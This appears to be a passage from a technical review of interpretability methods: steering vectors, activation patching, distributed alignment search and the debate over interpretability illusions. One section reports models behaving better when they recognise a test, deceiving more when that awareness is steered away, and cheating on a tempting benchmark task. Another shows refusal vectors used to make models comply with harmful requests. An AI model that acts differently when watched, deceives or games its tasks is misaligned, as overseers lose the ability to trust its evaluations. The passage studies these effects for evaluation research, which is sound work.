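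Late formation is especially plausible given the layers involved. The function vectors came from heads at layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, but the researchers added the vectors at layers 7 and 8, before those heads contribute anything in an ordinary run. The correct prompt's state at layer 7 or 8 may therefore contain very little about the task, which would explain why copying it fails and why the natural distance is so small. Copying the state just after those heads have run would be a fairer test of whether the function vector resembles something the model uses.

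The model also seems to compute with the function vector in a limited sense. Llama received the same vector on 64 prompts with different English words, and the right answer always competed with a wrong one from the same list. A push towards one Spanish word, or towards Spanish in general, couldn't favour the right translation each time, so later layers must somehow combine the vector's effect with the word in the prompt. In the running-total example, such a vector would act more like the instruction "add 2" than like the total. This fits the other results, because a model can compute with an injected vector that it would never produce at that layer.

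Shih and colleagues also tested whether the model quickly turns the vector into its own task state. They added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, in fourteen cases across four tasks. If the model had built its own task state by then, the effect should have survived the subtraction. The effect disappeared unless they waited until about layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama to subtract the vector, and by those depths comparison vectors could also affect the answer. The subtraction may have been too strong, though. If the layers in between had reduced a push of 10 to 5, subtracting 10 would leave a push of 5 in the opposite direction, which could cancel a task state that had formed. Resetting the hidden state's component along the vector to its value without the injection would avoid this problem.

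In a last test, the prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and the researchers swapped the assignment. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. A vector that represented "the correct answer" should have favoured whichever label was correct. In Qwen, steering favoured the second label under both assignments, by about 1.4 in log-probability when the first label was correct and 0.8 when the second was. In Llama, steering had almost no effect when the first label was correct, and favoured the first label by about 0.5 when the second was. These results rule out an abstract signal for correctness, but they are little evidence of whether the vectors represent a task such as translation, since neither label is a translation of anything.

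This weakens the hopeful view that a push succeeds by moving the state into the basin around a behaviour's natural states. If that had happened at the chosen layers, the correct prompt's own state should already have been in the basin, and copying it should have worked. The basin view is reasonable at layers where the natural states for two behaviours lie clearly apart, as they did where Finlayson and colleagues steered from English to Chinese. Where those states almost coincide, a push has no separate basin to reach, although one may still form at a later layer.

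### Reporting the dose

The coefficient of a steering vector is a poor measure of its strength. The coefficients in the two word tasks were 15 and 10, which look similar, but the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change. A more comparable measure is

dose = length of the injected vector ÷ typical length of the model's own change between the two kinds of prompt

with both lengths taken at the same layer and position. In the Colosseum example, the state changes from (3, 1) to (−1, 2) when the prompt names the Louvre. The change is (−4, 1), which has a length of about 4.1. The steering vector (−3, 1) has a length of about 3.2, so a coefficient of 1 gives a dose of 0.77 and a coefficient of 2 gives 1.53. A patch of the whole state always has a dose of about 1.

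The ratio of an injected vector's length to that of the natural change can be very large simply because the natural change is tiny, so it helps to report both lengths. In Qwen, the injected vector had a length of 211 and the natural change 2.7. In Llama, the lengths were 20 and 0.8. Compared with what the attention heads write on correct prompts, the injected vectors were only 15 times too large in Qwen and 10 times in Llama. The first comparison measures how far the injected vector departs from the states at the layer where it is added, and the second measures how far it exceeds the activity it came from.

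Comparing lengths also leaves out direction. If the natural change is (3, 4) and the injected vector is (10, 0), the dose is 10 ÷ 5, or 2. But the natural change moves the state only 3 units along the injected direction, so the injection moves it more than three times as far that way. Experimenters should also report how many positions receive the vector, because later attention heads can add up its effects across positions.

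Plotting behaviour against dose is more informative than testing a single dose. The curve would run from a dose below 1 up to the strength the experimenter chose, with comparison vectors of the same length at each step and a whole-state patch at a dose of 1. An effect that appears at a dose of 1 could still come from a dormant pathway, since the ones Liu and Chen planted responded to small pushes. Attributing an effect to the model's normal computation requires much more evidence if the effect appears only at a dose of 20 or 70.

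### Features at several times their natural strength

Anthropic's circuit-tracing research measures strength in a different natural unit, a feature's activation in an ordinary run. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku using a second network that approximates the outputs of the model's MLPs as sums of features. Each feature is active on certain kinds of text, such as text about Texas. The researchers can suppress a feature or set it to a multiple of its ordinary activation.

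Some of their experiments resemble the edit to the running total. The model outputs "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento". In another experiment, the model was about to complete a citation with the year 1995. The researchers replaced features for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with features for adding two numbers ending in 9, and the year became 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. A direct push towards "Sacramento", or towards a final 8, would give the same results. An experimenter could rule out the push towards "Sacramento" by keeping the California features and asking for the state's largest city, which should now be Los Angeles.

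They also replaced features for "small" with features for "hot" in prompts that asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model gave an opposite of "hot" in the right language each time, although the injected features came from an English prompt. This rules out a push towards one particular word, but the injection could still have pushed the model towards the general idea of cold. Asking for a synonym instead would help to test this too, because an injected "hot" should then lead to a word for hot things, while an injected idea of cold should not.

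Some interventions needed high strengths. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their activation in a prompt that asked for a synonym. The switch started to work at about four times that activation in all three languages. They call this an "unnatural strength". In an experiment on a disguised request for bomb-making instructions, they set a feature for making a bomb to ten times the activation it reached later in the same answer, and the model could then refuse immediately.

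A high multiplier doesn't necessarily produce an unnaturally large change in the model's state. Suppose the state naturally changes by 8 units when a prompt asks for a synonym, and the features researchers found account for 2 of them. Setting those features to four times their natural activation then produces a change of 8 units, which matches the natural change in size but not necessarily in detail. If the features accounted for all 8 units, the same multiplier would produce a change of 32. Lindsey and colleagues, discussing the high strengths in another set of experiments, suggest that the features and connections they had identified captured only part of the mechanism. This fits the first case, but confirming it would require measuring the whole change in the state.

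How strongly features must be injected to change the answer can also be evidence about the model's computation. When the researchers replaced Texas with something other than a US state, they sometimes had to inject the new features more strongly. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the computation that the prompt had started. The comparison is useful because only the injected content changed, while the prompt and method stayed the same.

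### Low light in fruit flies

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with stimulation strength, and often have no natural unit to measure it in. In *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons in regulating innate and learned behaviors*, Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025) used light to activate a group of dopamine neurons in fruit flies. These neurons respond to sugar and help flies learn which smells predict a reward. As expected, flies later preferred a smell they had met during the stimulation. But while the light was on, they avoided the lit areas, moved faster and ate less sugar. This avoidance was surprising, so the researchers had to consider whether they had driven the neurons too hard.

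The researchers think the effect doesn't depend on extreme stimulation, because the flies avoided the light over a wide range of intensities, including some very low compared with those needed to affect behaviour through other neurons in the central brain. This is good evidence for avoidance. It is weaker for eating, which fell clearly at 13.5 microwatts per square millimetre but not significantly at 3.8. Light intensity also doesn't measure firing, so a dim light could still excite these neurons more than sugar does. Recording their responses to both would show how strong the stimulation is relative to a natural response, much as the distance between two prompts' states gives a natural scale for a steering vector.

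Even at the right strength, the light may produce the wrong pattern of activity, because it activates the whole group together, whereas the neurons' responses to natural stimuli differ in size and timing. Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues say they probably didn't reproduce the natural pattern. None of the smaller subsets they tested for avoidance produced it, so the effect may come from an untested subset or from activating many subsets at once. Silencing the neurons while flies fed on sugar also made them eat less, which suggests that the natural activity supports eating, though someone who had only activated the neurons could have concluded the opposite. Another laboratory found that flies preferred to have the same neurons activated, again over a range of light intensities, and the researchers can't explain the disagreement.

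## Tracing how a steering vector acts and trying rival vectors

Even at a natural strength, a steering vector may affect the output through a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use, and a quite different vector might have worked just as well. Experimenters can study the pathway by blocking parts of the vector's effect one at a time, and they can test whether the vector is special by building rival vectors and comparing the results. Refusal is a convenient behaviour for both kinds of experiment because one vector can make a chat model refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones.

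### Where a head looks and what it copies

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced refusal vectors through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They built each vector by subtracting the average state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Adding it at every position made the models refuse at least 97 of 100 harmless requests. Subtracting it made them comply with 80 to 85 of 100 harmful ones.

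An attention head does two things that a vector could change. Its QK (query-key) part compares the current position with each earlier one and gives every position a weight, so it decides where the head looks. The weights add up to 1. Its OV (output-value) part multiplies the states by a fixed matrix *W*, which decides what the head copies. With *a* for the weights and *h* for the normalised states, the head adds this to the residual stream:

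*a*₁*h*₁*W* + *a*₂*h*₂*W* + …

To test the QK part, Cheng and colleagues ran the model without steering on the same text, saved all the attention weights, and forced the steered run to use them. They blocked other parts of the effect in similar ways. Each time, they measured how far compliance rates moved back towards normal, averaging over the three models and both kinds of request.

| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of the steering effect |
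|---|---|
| All changes to where heads look | 8.8 percentage points |
| All changes to what heads copy | 64.0 |
| The vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 47.0 |
| The vector's direct effect on the MLPs | 45.2 |

Refusal steering therefore works mostly by changing what attention heads copy and what the MLPs compute. The attention weights still matter somewhat, since freezing them in Llama reduced compliance with harmful requests from 85% to 70%.

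The QK part plays a small role partly because the same vector *s* is added at every position. If we ignore normalisation, a head that gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two positions copies 0.7*sW* + 0.3*sW* = *sW*, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same result. The vector's direct contribution through a head therefore can't depend on the head's attention weights. Adding a vector at a single position would be a harder test, because later heads would have to attend to that position to pick it up.

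### A shared route, but perhaps not the usual one

Cheng and colleagues also looked for the circuit that carries the steering effect. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text and used gradients to estimate how much of the effect passes through each connection. About 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect on the logits.

They then trained two more vectors each for Gemma and Llama, using methods that adjust the vector until the model is more likely to give the wanted replies. The three vectors for each model pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. Yet about 90% or more of the connections in one vector's circuit also appeared in another's, and a circuit found with one vector accounted for most of the effect of the others. Random circuits twice the size accounted for less than 10%.

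This is good evidence that the three vectors don't each work through a different quirk of the model, but much weaker evidence that they work through its normal route to a refusal. The researchers added all three at the same layer and selected or trained them to change the same behaviour, so they could all work through the same dormant pathway.

Settling this would require comparing the steering circuits with the circuit that makes an unsteered model refuse a harmful request and answer a similar harmless one. Cheng and colleagues' main experiments compare only steered runs with unsteered ones. To refuse without steering, the model has to detect that the request is harmful, and some heads presumably need to attend to the right words. A vector added everywhere can make the model refuse without that step. The steering and unsteered circuits might share little more than their last few connections,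 which would also be compatible with a steered state landing in the refusal basin.

The same study found that most of a vector's entries are dispensable. Using gradients to choose which entries to keep, the researchers set about 85% of them to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama, and kept most of the effect. In one test on Llama, keeping only nine of the vector's 3,072 entries reduced the success rate by about 5%. Dropping the smallest entries worked nearly as well up to about 80%, and dropping entries at random did little harm up to about 40%. The signal seems to be highly redundant, so many different subsets of the vector would work, and the nine-entry result doesn't show that the model represents refusal in a handful of numbers.

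### Why many vectors can have the same effect

A little algebra explains why rivals are to be expected. For a small push, the change in the logits is roughly proportional to the push:

change in logits ≈ *Jv*

*v* is the steering vector, and *J* is the Jacobian, a table of numbers that gives the change in each logit per unit of change in each entry of the state. If later layers ignore some direction *n*, then *Jn* = 0, so *J*(*v* + *n*) = *Jv* + *Jn* = *Jv*. Adding any amount of *n* to *v* therefore gives a new vector with the same effect.

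Suppose a state has two numbers and later layers respond only to their sum. Adding (2, 0), (0, 2) or (−1, 3) to the state raises the sum by 2, so all three vectors have the same effect. The first two are at right angles, and the third points partly away from the first, with a cosine of −0.32.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude from this argument that behaviour alone can't identify a unique steering vector. The algebra is right, but *J* changes from prompt to prompt. If one prompt's answer depends on the sum of the two numbers and another's depends on the first number plus twice the second, every nonzero push changes at least one answer. Testing on more varied prompts therefore rules out more rivals. The argument also applies only to pushes small enough for the approximation to hold.

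Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded states on 200 prompts and found that the states varied appreciably in only about 60 of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions. They treat the remaining dimensions as inert. But later layers may respond strongly to a direction that natural states never take, as with a dormant pathway, so how much later layers ignore still has to be tested. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether the directions natural states barely use are the same ones later layers ignore.

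Their main experiment has a similar weakness. They built vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They added a random perpendicular vector to each one, and classifiers scored the resulting text for the trait. The scores differed on average by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they consider negligible. However, the random vectors had a length of 1, while the steering vectors were raw differences between average states, which can be much longer. If a steering vector has a length of 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than six degrees, so we would expect little effect on the text.

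A further test added perpendicular vectors of the same length as the steering vector, and these clearly did change the model's output. In Qwen, steering towards formality moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the distances were 113.1 and 118.2.

Venkatesh and Kurapath still interpret this as equivalence, because adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length changes the state √2 times as much as adding the perpendicular one. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the ratios in Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. The lower ratios in Llama would result if the steering vector simply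 had more effect than a random one.

### Rivals that work on average

Comparing ways of building vectors gives better evidence for rival vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested seven kinds of training prompt on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 7B Chat. The prompts varied in whether they included an instruction to show the behaviour, worked examples, or an answer already filled in at the end. Vectors built from different kinds of prompt for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt was clearly better.

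Those vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, but their effects on individual questions agreed much less and were negatively correlated for some pairs of prompt types. An experimenter who compares only averages could therefore mistake vectors with different effects for equivalent ones. Rival vectors built for a different purpose are also worth testing, since in Qwen a function vector for another task favoured the past tense as effectively as the intended vector did.

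A steering vector can still be informative when a rival works equally well. All three vectors in the toy example work because they raise the sum, which shows that later layers respond to the sum. If ordinary prompts change only the first number, then (2, 0) changes the state as those prompts do, while (0, 2) creates a state that the model never produces on its own. Both vectors lead to the same answer, so the experimenter has to look at ordinary runs to choose between them.

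### Predicting where steering will work

Two measurements on ordinary runs predict fairly well whether a steering vector will succeed. One is how closely the differences averaged to make the vector agree with each other. Each difference is between the model's states on two matched prompts. If the differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.89 with it. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average is (1, 0) and the cosines are only 0.32, so the average describes neither pair of prompts well.

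Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement was associated with larger steering effects and with fewer questions on which steering backfired. The vector made the intended answer less likely on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering also worked better where the two groups of states overlapped less along the vector.

Agreement among the differences is a useful sign that the model's own states move in a consistent direction when the behaviour changes, but the training prompts can inflate it. Adding instructions or worked examples to those prompts made the differences agree much more, and the resulting vectors steered no better. Presumably every pair then contained the same difference in wording, which would increase agreement whether or not the vectors captured the behaviour.

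The other predictor is how well the answer can already be decoded from an intermediate state using the model's output step. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measures this with the "logit lens", which computes logits directly from the state at some layer, skipping the remaining layers. A layer's score is the share of prompts on which the correct token gets the highest logit. Across 24 pairs of answer classes in five models, the rank correlation between a pair's best score at any layer and the largest effect of steering was between 0.86 and 0.91.

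Some of that correlation comes from concepts that score near zero, which rarely respond to steering. Among pairs that scored above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in three others.

A trained probe separated the classes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering in the early layers had no effect. High probe accuracy therefore did not identify the layers where steering works.

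### Does the vector only bias the output?

Billa's explanation for the result is that the output step is roughly linear, so adding a vector to the state adds roughly the logits that the vector would give by itself. A vector that the output step maps to "Paris" therefore makes "Paris" more likely. When Billa steered Gemma towards Paris on prompts about London, steering at layer 13 of 26 had no effect, but steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

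By layer 22, the earlier layers have finished their work at that position, so the vector didn't change how they recalled where Big Ben is. The effect needn't be artificial, because in ordinary runs the answer also becomes readable by the output step at about this depth. But the vector then probably changes the answer itself, not the model's record of where the landmark stands. One way to check is to ask which currency people use where Big Ben stands. If the vector changed the recorded location to Paris, the model should answer "euro". If it only makes the word "Paris" more likely, the answer should stay "pound" or turn into nonsense.

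In refusal steering, by contrast, later components clearly transform the vector a good deal before it affects the output. When Cheng and colleagues blocked a refusal vector's effect on the heads or the MLPs, the steering effect fell by 45 points or more each time. If the vector worked only by biasing the output directly, blocking either would have changed little, because the vector would still have reached the output through the residual stream. One of their Gemma vectors also looked like nonsense through the logit lens, with top tokens such as "httphttps", but after passing through the OV part of certain heads it gave words like "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never". The researchers picked these words from each head's top 20, so the full lists are less tidy.

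Billa's score is therefore best suited to the cases Billa tested, where the answer is a single token. In those cases, a high score predicts success partly because a push towards the answer at a high-scoring layer needs little further computation. Someone who wants to change an earlier step in the model's reasoning may do worse by choosing the layer with the highest score.

### Suppressing the representation of being tested

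These checks matter most when a developer uses steering to decide whether a model is safe. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, and then behave worse in real use. Anthropic has steered Claude models against their internal representation of being tested to see whether they misbehaved more. Claude Mythos Preview behaved slightly worse. In Claude Opus 4.7, steering with the same three contrastive vectors raised deception more than it had in earlier models.

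Subtracting the vector may increase deception for at least two reasons. The model may no longer suspect a test, and so behave as it would outside one. Or the vector may include something like caution or honesty, so that subtracting it makes the model behave worse in any setting. This could easily happen if the test-like prompts used to build the vector contain more moral dilemmas than the ordinary prompts.

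Trying the same vector on scenarios the model takes to be real would help separate the two. Suppose a model deceives in 2% of scenarios that look like tests and in 10% of equally tempting ones that look real.

| What subtracting the vector does | Deception when the scenario looks like a test | Deception when it looks real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 10% |
| Removes the suspicion of a test | 10% | 10% |
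| Makes deception more likely everywhere | 10% | 18% |

A developer who looked only at the test-like scenarios couldn't tell the last two rows apart. Random vectors of the same length are a necessary control, but they can't rule out the last row because they are unlikely to contain much honesty. Vectors for caution or moral seriousness would be better rivals. Agreement among several awareness vectors is also weaker evidence than it seems if they all come from similar prompts.

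If deception doesn't rise at all, the developer has learned even less, because later layers may have counteracted the steering, or the model may recognise tests through a representation that none of the vectors changes.

Anthropic also measures how often evaluation awareness appears to affect a model's choices, without intervening on that awareness. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores it. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. This connection is the judge's interpretation, and nobody has changed the awareness to see whether the choice changes too.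 cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

Changing the prompt is a simpler way to get such an estimate, and it keeps the model in states it produces by itself. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to the start of a task designed to tempt models into cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the result covers one sentence and one task. The sentence might also have reduced cheating by suggesting that somebody cares about behaviour, whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

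Testing the prompt and the vector together would be more informative. If an awareness vector captures what the sentence changes in Fable 5.2, subtracting it while the sentence is present should bring cheating back up to about 34%. A matching vector in Fable 5.1 should make little difference on the same task, because that model cheats almost as often when the prompt tells it about the benchmark as when it doesn't.

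## Comparing a learned direction with a copy of the whole state

Researchers can compute a steering vector without training by subtracting one average state from another. Many instead train a direction until patching along it produces the answer they want. Training can find representations that averaging would miss, but it makes a successful intervention weaker evidence about the model's own computation, because the direction was selected to produce that answer. Copying the whole state from another run involves no training, so it is a baseline for judging a learned direction.

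### How distributed alignment search works

In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might follow and then looks for the directions that represent the algorithm's variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where".

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduce the method with a tiny network that receives two inputs, *p* and *q*, and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units mix the inputs:

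H1 = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*
H2 = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The network answers "true" if H1 + H2 is above 1.8. Suppose an experimenter thinks that H1 stores *p*. They run the network on the base input (0, 1), which gives the state (−0.34, 0.94), and replace H1 with its value from the source input (1, 1). If H1 stored *p*, the answer should become "true", because *q* is already 1. But the new state is (0.60, 0.94), and its sum is only 1.54, so the answer stays "false".

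The network represents *p* along a direction that involves both units. Raising *p* from 0 to 1 moves the state by (0.94, 0.34). Patching along that direction gives (0.60, 1.28), whose components sum to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

If *h* is the base state, Δ is the source state minus the base state, and *d* is a direction of length 1, then patching along *d* gives

*h* + (*d* · Δ) *d*

This replaces the base state's component along *d* with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to *d* unchanged. In a real model, nobody knows *d* in advance, so DAS learns it. It starts from a random direction, patches along it for many pairs of inputs, and adjusts the direction to bring the outputs closer to those the algorithm predicts. For a variable that needs several dimensions, it learns a rotation of the state, replaces some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, and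 rotates back. Researchers usually score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched output matches the algorithm's prediction.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about which variable a direction represents. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% with DAS on two tasks. In one, a network received four items and judged whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. The directions DAS found represented the two comparisons. In the other, a language model judged whether a sentence entails another that differs from it in one word, such as "mammal" in place of "dog". DAS found what looked like a representation of the relation between the two words, but further analysis split it into separate representations of each word.

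### A mixture of an ignored unit and a dormant one

A direction can also give the right output through a route that the network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network of three hidden units. For an input *x*, the hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = *x*

Unit 1 does not affect the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 for every input. The network relies on unit 3. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

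| What the experimenter copies from the source run | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, *d* is about (0.71, 0.71, 0). The state changes by (4, 0, 4) between the two runs, so *d* · Δ is about 2.83, and the patch adds 2.83*d*, or (2, 2, 0). The size of the patch depends on unit 1, which differs between the runs, but the output changes because of unit 2. Unit 3 keeps its old value of 1. An experimenter who trained a direction to produce the source's output could end up with this mixture and would not be able to detect the mistake from the output alone.

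Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that mention two people and stop just before naming the one who receives something. In one example, the sentence mentions Mary and John, then mentions John again as the giver of a bottle of milk, and the model completes it with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal where the repeated name first appears, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The layer 8 MLP seemed to contribute almost nothing.

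The researchers nevertheless trained a DAS direction in that MLP's activity. They patched along it between sentences that mention the two names in opposite orders, which should make the later heads wrongly copy the repeated name. They measured how much the patch reduced the correct name's logit lead on sentences with names and templates not used in training.

| Patch from the other sentence | Reduction in the correct name's lead |
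|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The MLP's whole activity | −8% |
| The part of the learned direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| The part that the MLP's output ignores | 0% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the correct name's lead, but patching one direction within it nearly halved that lead. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output. The learned direction relied heavily on those dimensions. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect can't depend on anything the MLP learned.

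They found the same pattern for facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching along one learned direction in an MLP could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's city from Paris to Rome, while patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. They also showed that in layers 20 to 35, edits made with ROME, the weight-editing method that Hase and colleagues tested, closely resemble an intervention along a single direction. An edit could therefore work through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain why tracing a fact didn't help choose where to edit it.

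DAS did better in the residual stream after layer 8, where the learned direction reduced the lead by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. After removal of the part that does not affect the relevant later heads, the direction still reduced the lead by 127.5%. Its cosine with the direction that most affects those heads' attention was about 0.78. Makelov and colleagues therefore regard the learned direction as largely faithful to the model's computation, and recommend using DAS in the residual stream and checking the result by other means.

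### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such directions illusions. Their best argument is that removing the part of a direction that later components ignore also damages directions that everyone accepts. A network's natural states usually vary partly in ways that later components ignore, so a faithful direction can have such a part too.

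In the three-unit network, unit 3 is the accepted route. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect. By this test, unit 3 would count as an illusion even though it is the real route.

The effect drops to a fifth because the remaining vector is shorter than 1. Stretching it back to length 1 restores the full effect, but the same is true of the misleading mixture of units 1 and 2. Without stretching, the mixture keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the real route. The test therefore can't identify the real route in this network, with or without stretching.

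Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from real models. The direction in the MLP changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. By contrast, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which extended DAS to learn how many dimensions to swap, reported accuracy of around 85% on the Alpaca language model, even in demanding tests. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, and that three with this much effect would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiment on facts is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer.

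The two sides still disagree about how to describe what happens inside the MLP. In the three-unit network, patching along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4. We could say that the network has an ignored unit and a dormant one, or that it has two active routes that always cancel. Both descriptions predict the same result for every input and every patch. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first for real models, because near-perfect cancellation in layer after layer seems unlikely. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as "latent causal structure" and consider it worth discovering.

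For understanding normal use, the −8% matters more than whether the MLP's parts are dormant or cancel out. In either case, the MLP as a whole doesn't help convey the order of the names to the output on these sentences.

### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

Copying the whole state reduced the correct name's lead by 123.6%. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept had a larger effect than this. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how this can happen in *Whose Effect Is It?*.

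They measure the output by the log odds of the source's answer over the base's. The gradient *w* lists how much this quantity changes per unit of change in each entry of the state. A small change *v* therefore changes the log odds by about *w* · *v*, and patching along *d* changes them by about

(*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ)

We can split the state into directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The pieces (*d*₁ · Δ)*d*₁, (*d*₂ · Δ)*d*₂ and so on add up to Δ, so their effects add up to *w* · Δ, which is the effect of copying the whole state. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if copying the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction.

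Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) and the state changes by (3, −1) between the two runs.

| Patch | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (3, −1) | 2 |
| First number | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Second number | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Best single direction, about (0.97, 0.23) | (2.62, 0.62) | 3.24 |
| Direction at right angles to it | (0.38, −1.62) | −1.24 |

The best direction lies halfway between the gradient and the change in the state. If *d* makes an angle α with *w* and an angle β with Δ, its effect is |*w*||Δ| cos α cos β. For directions between the two, α + β is fixed, and the product of the cosines is largest when α and β are equal. This gives a maximum of

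½(*w* · Δ + |*w*||Δ|) = ½(2 + √20) ≈ 3.24

The best direction has more effect than copying the whole state because it combines the way the inputs differ with the way the output responds. It doesn't isolate what differs between the inputs any better, since it raises the second number by 0.62 even though that number is 1 lower in the source run.

The calculation is only approximate in a real model, because it treats the output as a linear function of the state. It is exact in the three-unit network, where the best direction would raise the output by about 8.3, about twice the real increase from 1 to 5.

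### How often learned directions exceed the whole state

DAS usually trains a direction with cross-entropy, a measure of error that keeps falling as the probability of the wanted answer approaches 1, so training favors directions that raise this probability above its value in the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested how much this matters at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state reproduces the source run's answer exactly. They call the change in log odds from copying the whole state the total effect.

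They trained single directions in fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. When trained with cross-entropy, the learned direction had a larger effect than the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. They then started from the same random directions but trained them to match the total effect, penalising both overshoot and undershoot. The median difference from the total effect was then only 3%.

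The excess can be so large because of the angle between the change in the state and the direction that affects the output. On tasks with two possible answers, the typical angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the whole-state effect.

The researchers compared the two methods at 18,221 places in six smaller models, each place being a particular layer and part of a sentence. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them, typically by 0.14 of the total effect. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a film review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". The source review replaces "sweet" with "vile" and "cherished" with "hated", which moves the model's verdict from "great" towards "terrible". At the verb in layer 10, copying the whole state moved the answer by 0.09 of the total effect, while the learned direction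 moved it by 0.86.

Most of this difference depended on attention. When the researchers fixed all later attention weights at their unpatched values, the learned direction's effect fell from 0.86 to 0.09. The patch had made later heads attend more to the verb. In one training run, almost all of the effect came from turning positive reviews negative. Patching negative reviews toward positive moved the answer by only 0.03, which we wouldn't expect from a direction that simply represents sentiment.

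Across all places, fixing attention removed 58% of the learned directions' excess but only 10% of the whole-state effect. Attention weights mattered much less for the refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues traced, but those vectors were present at every position, while the patches here changed only one position.

The learned direction had an effect at 4,300 places where copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. These effects resemble the pernicious departures that Grant and colleagues describe, but most were small, with a median of 0.04 of the total effect.

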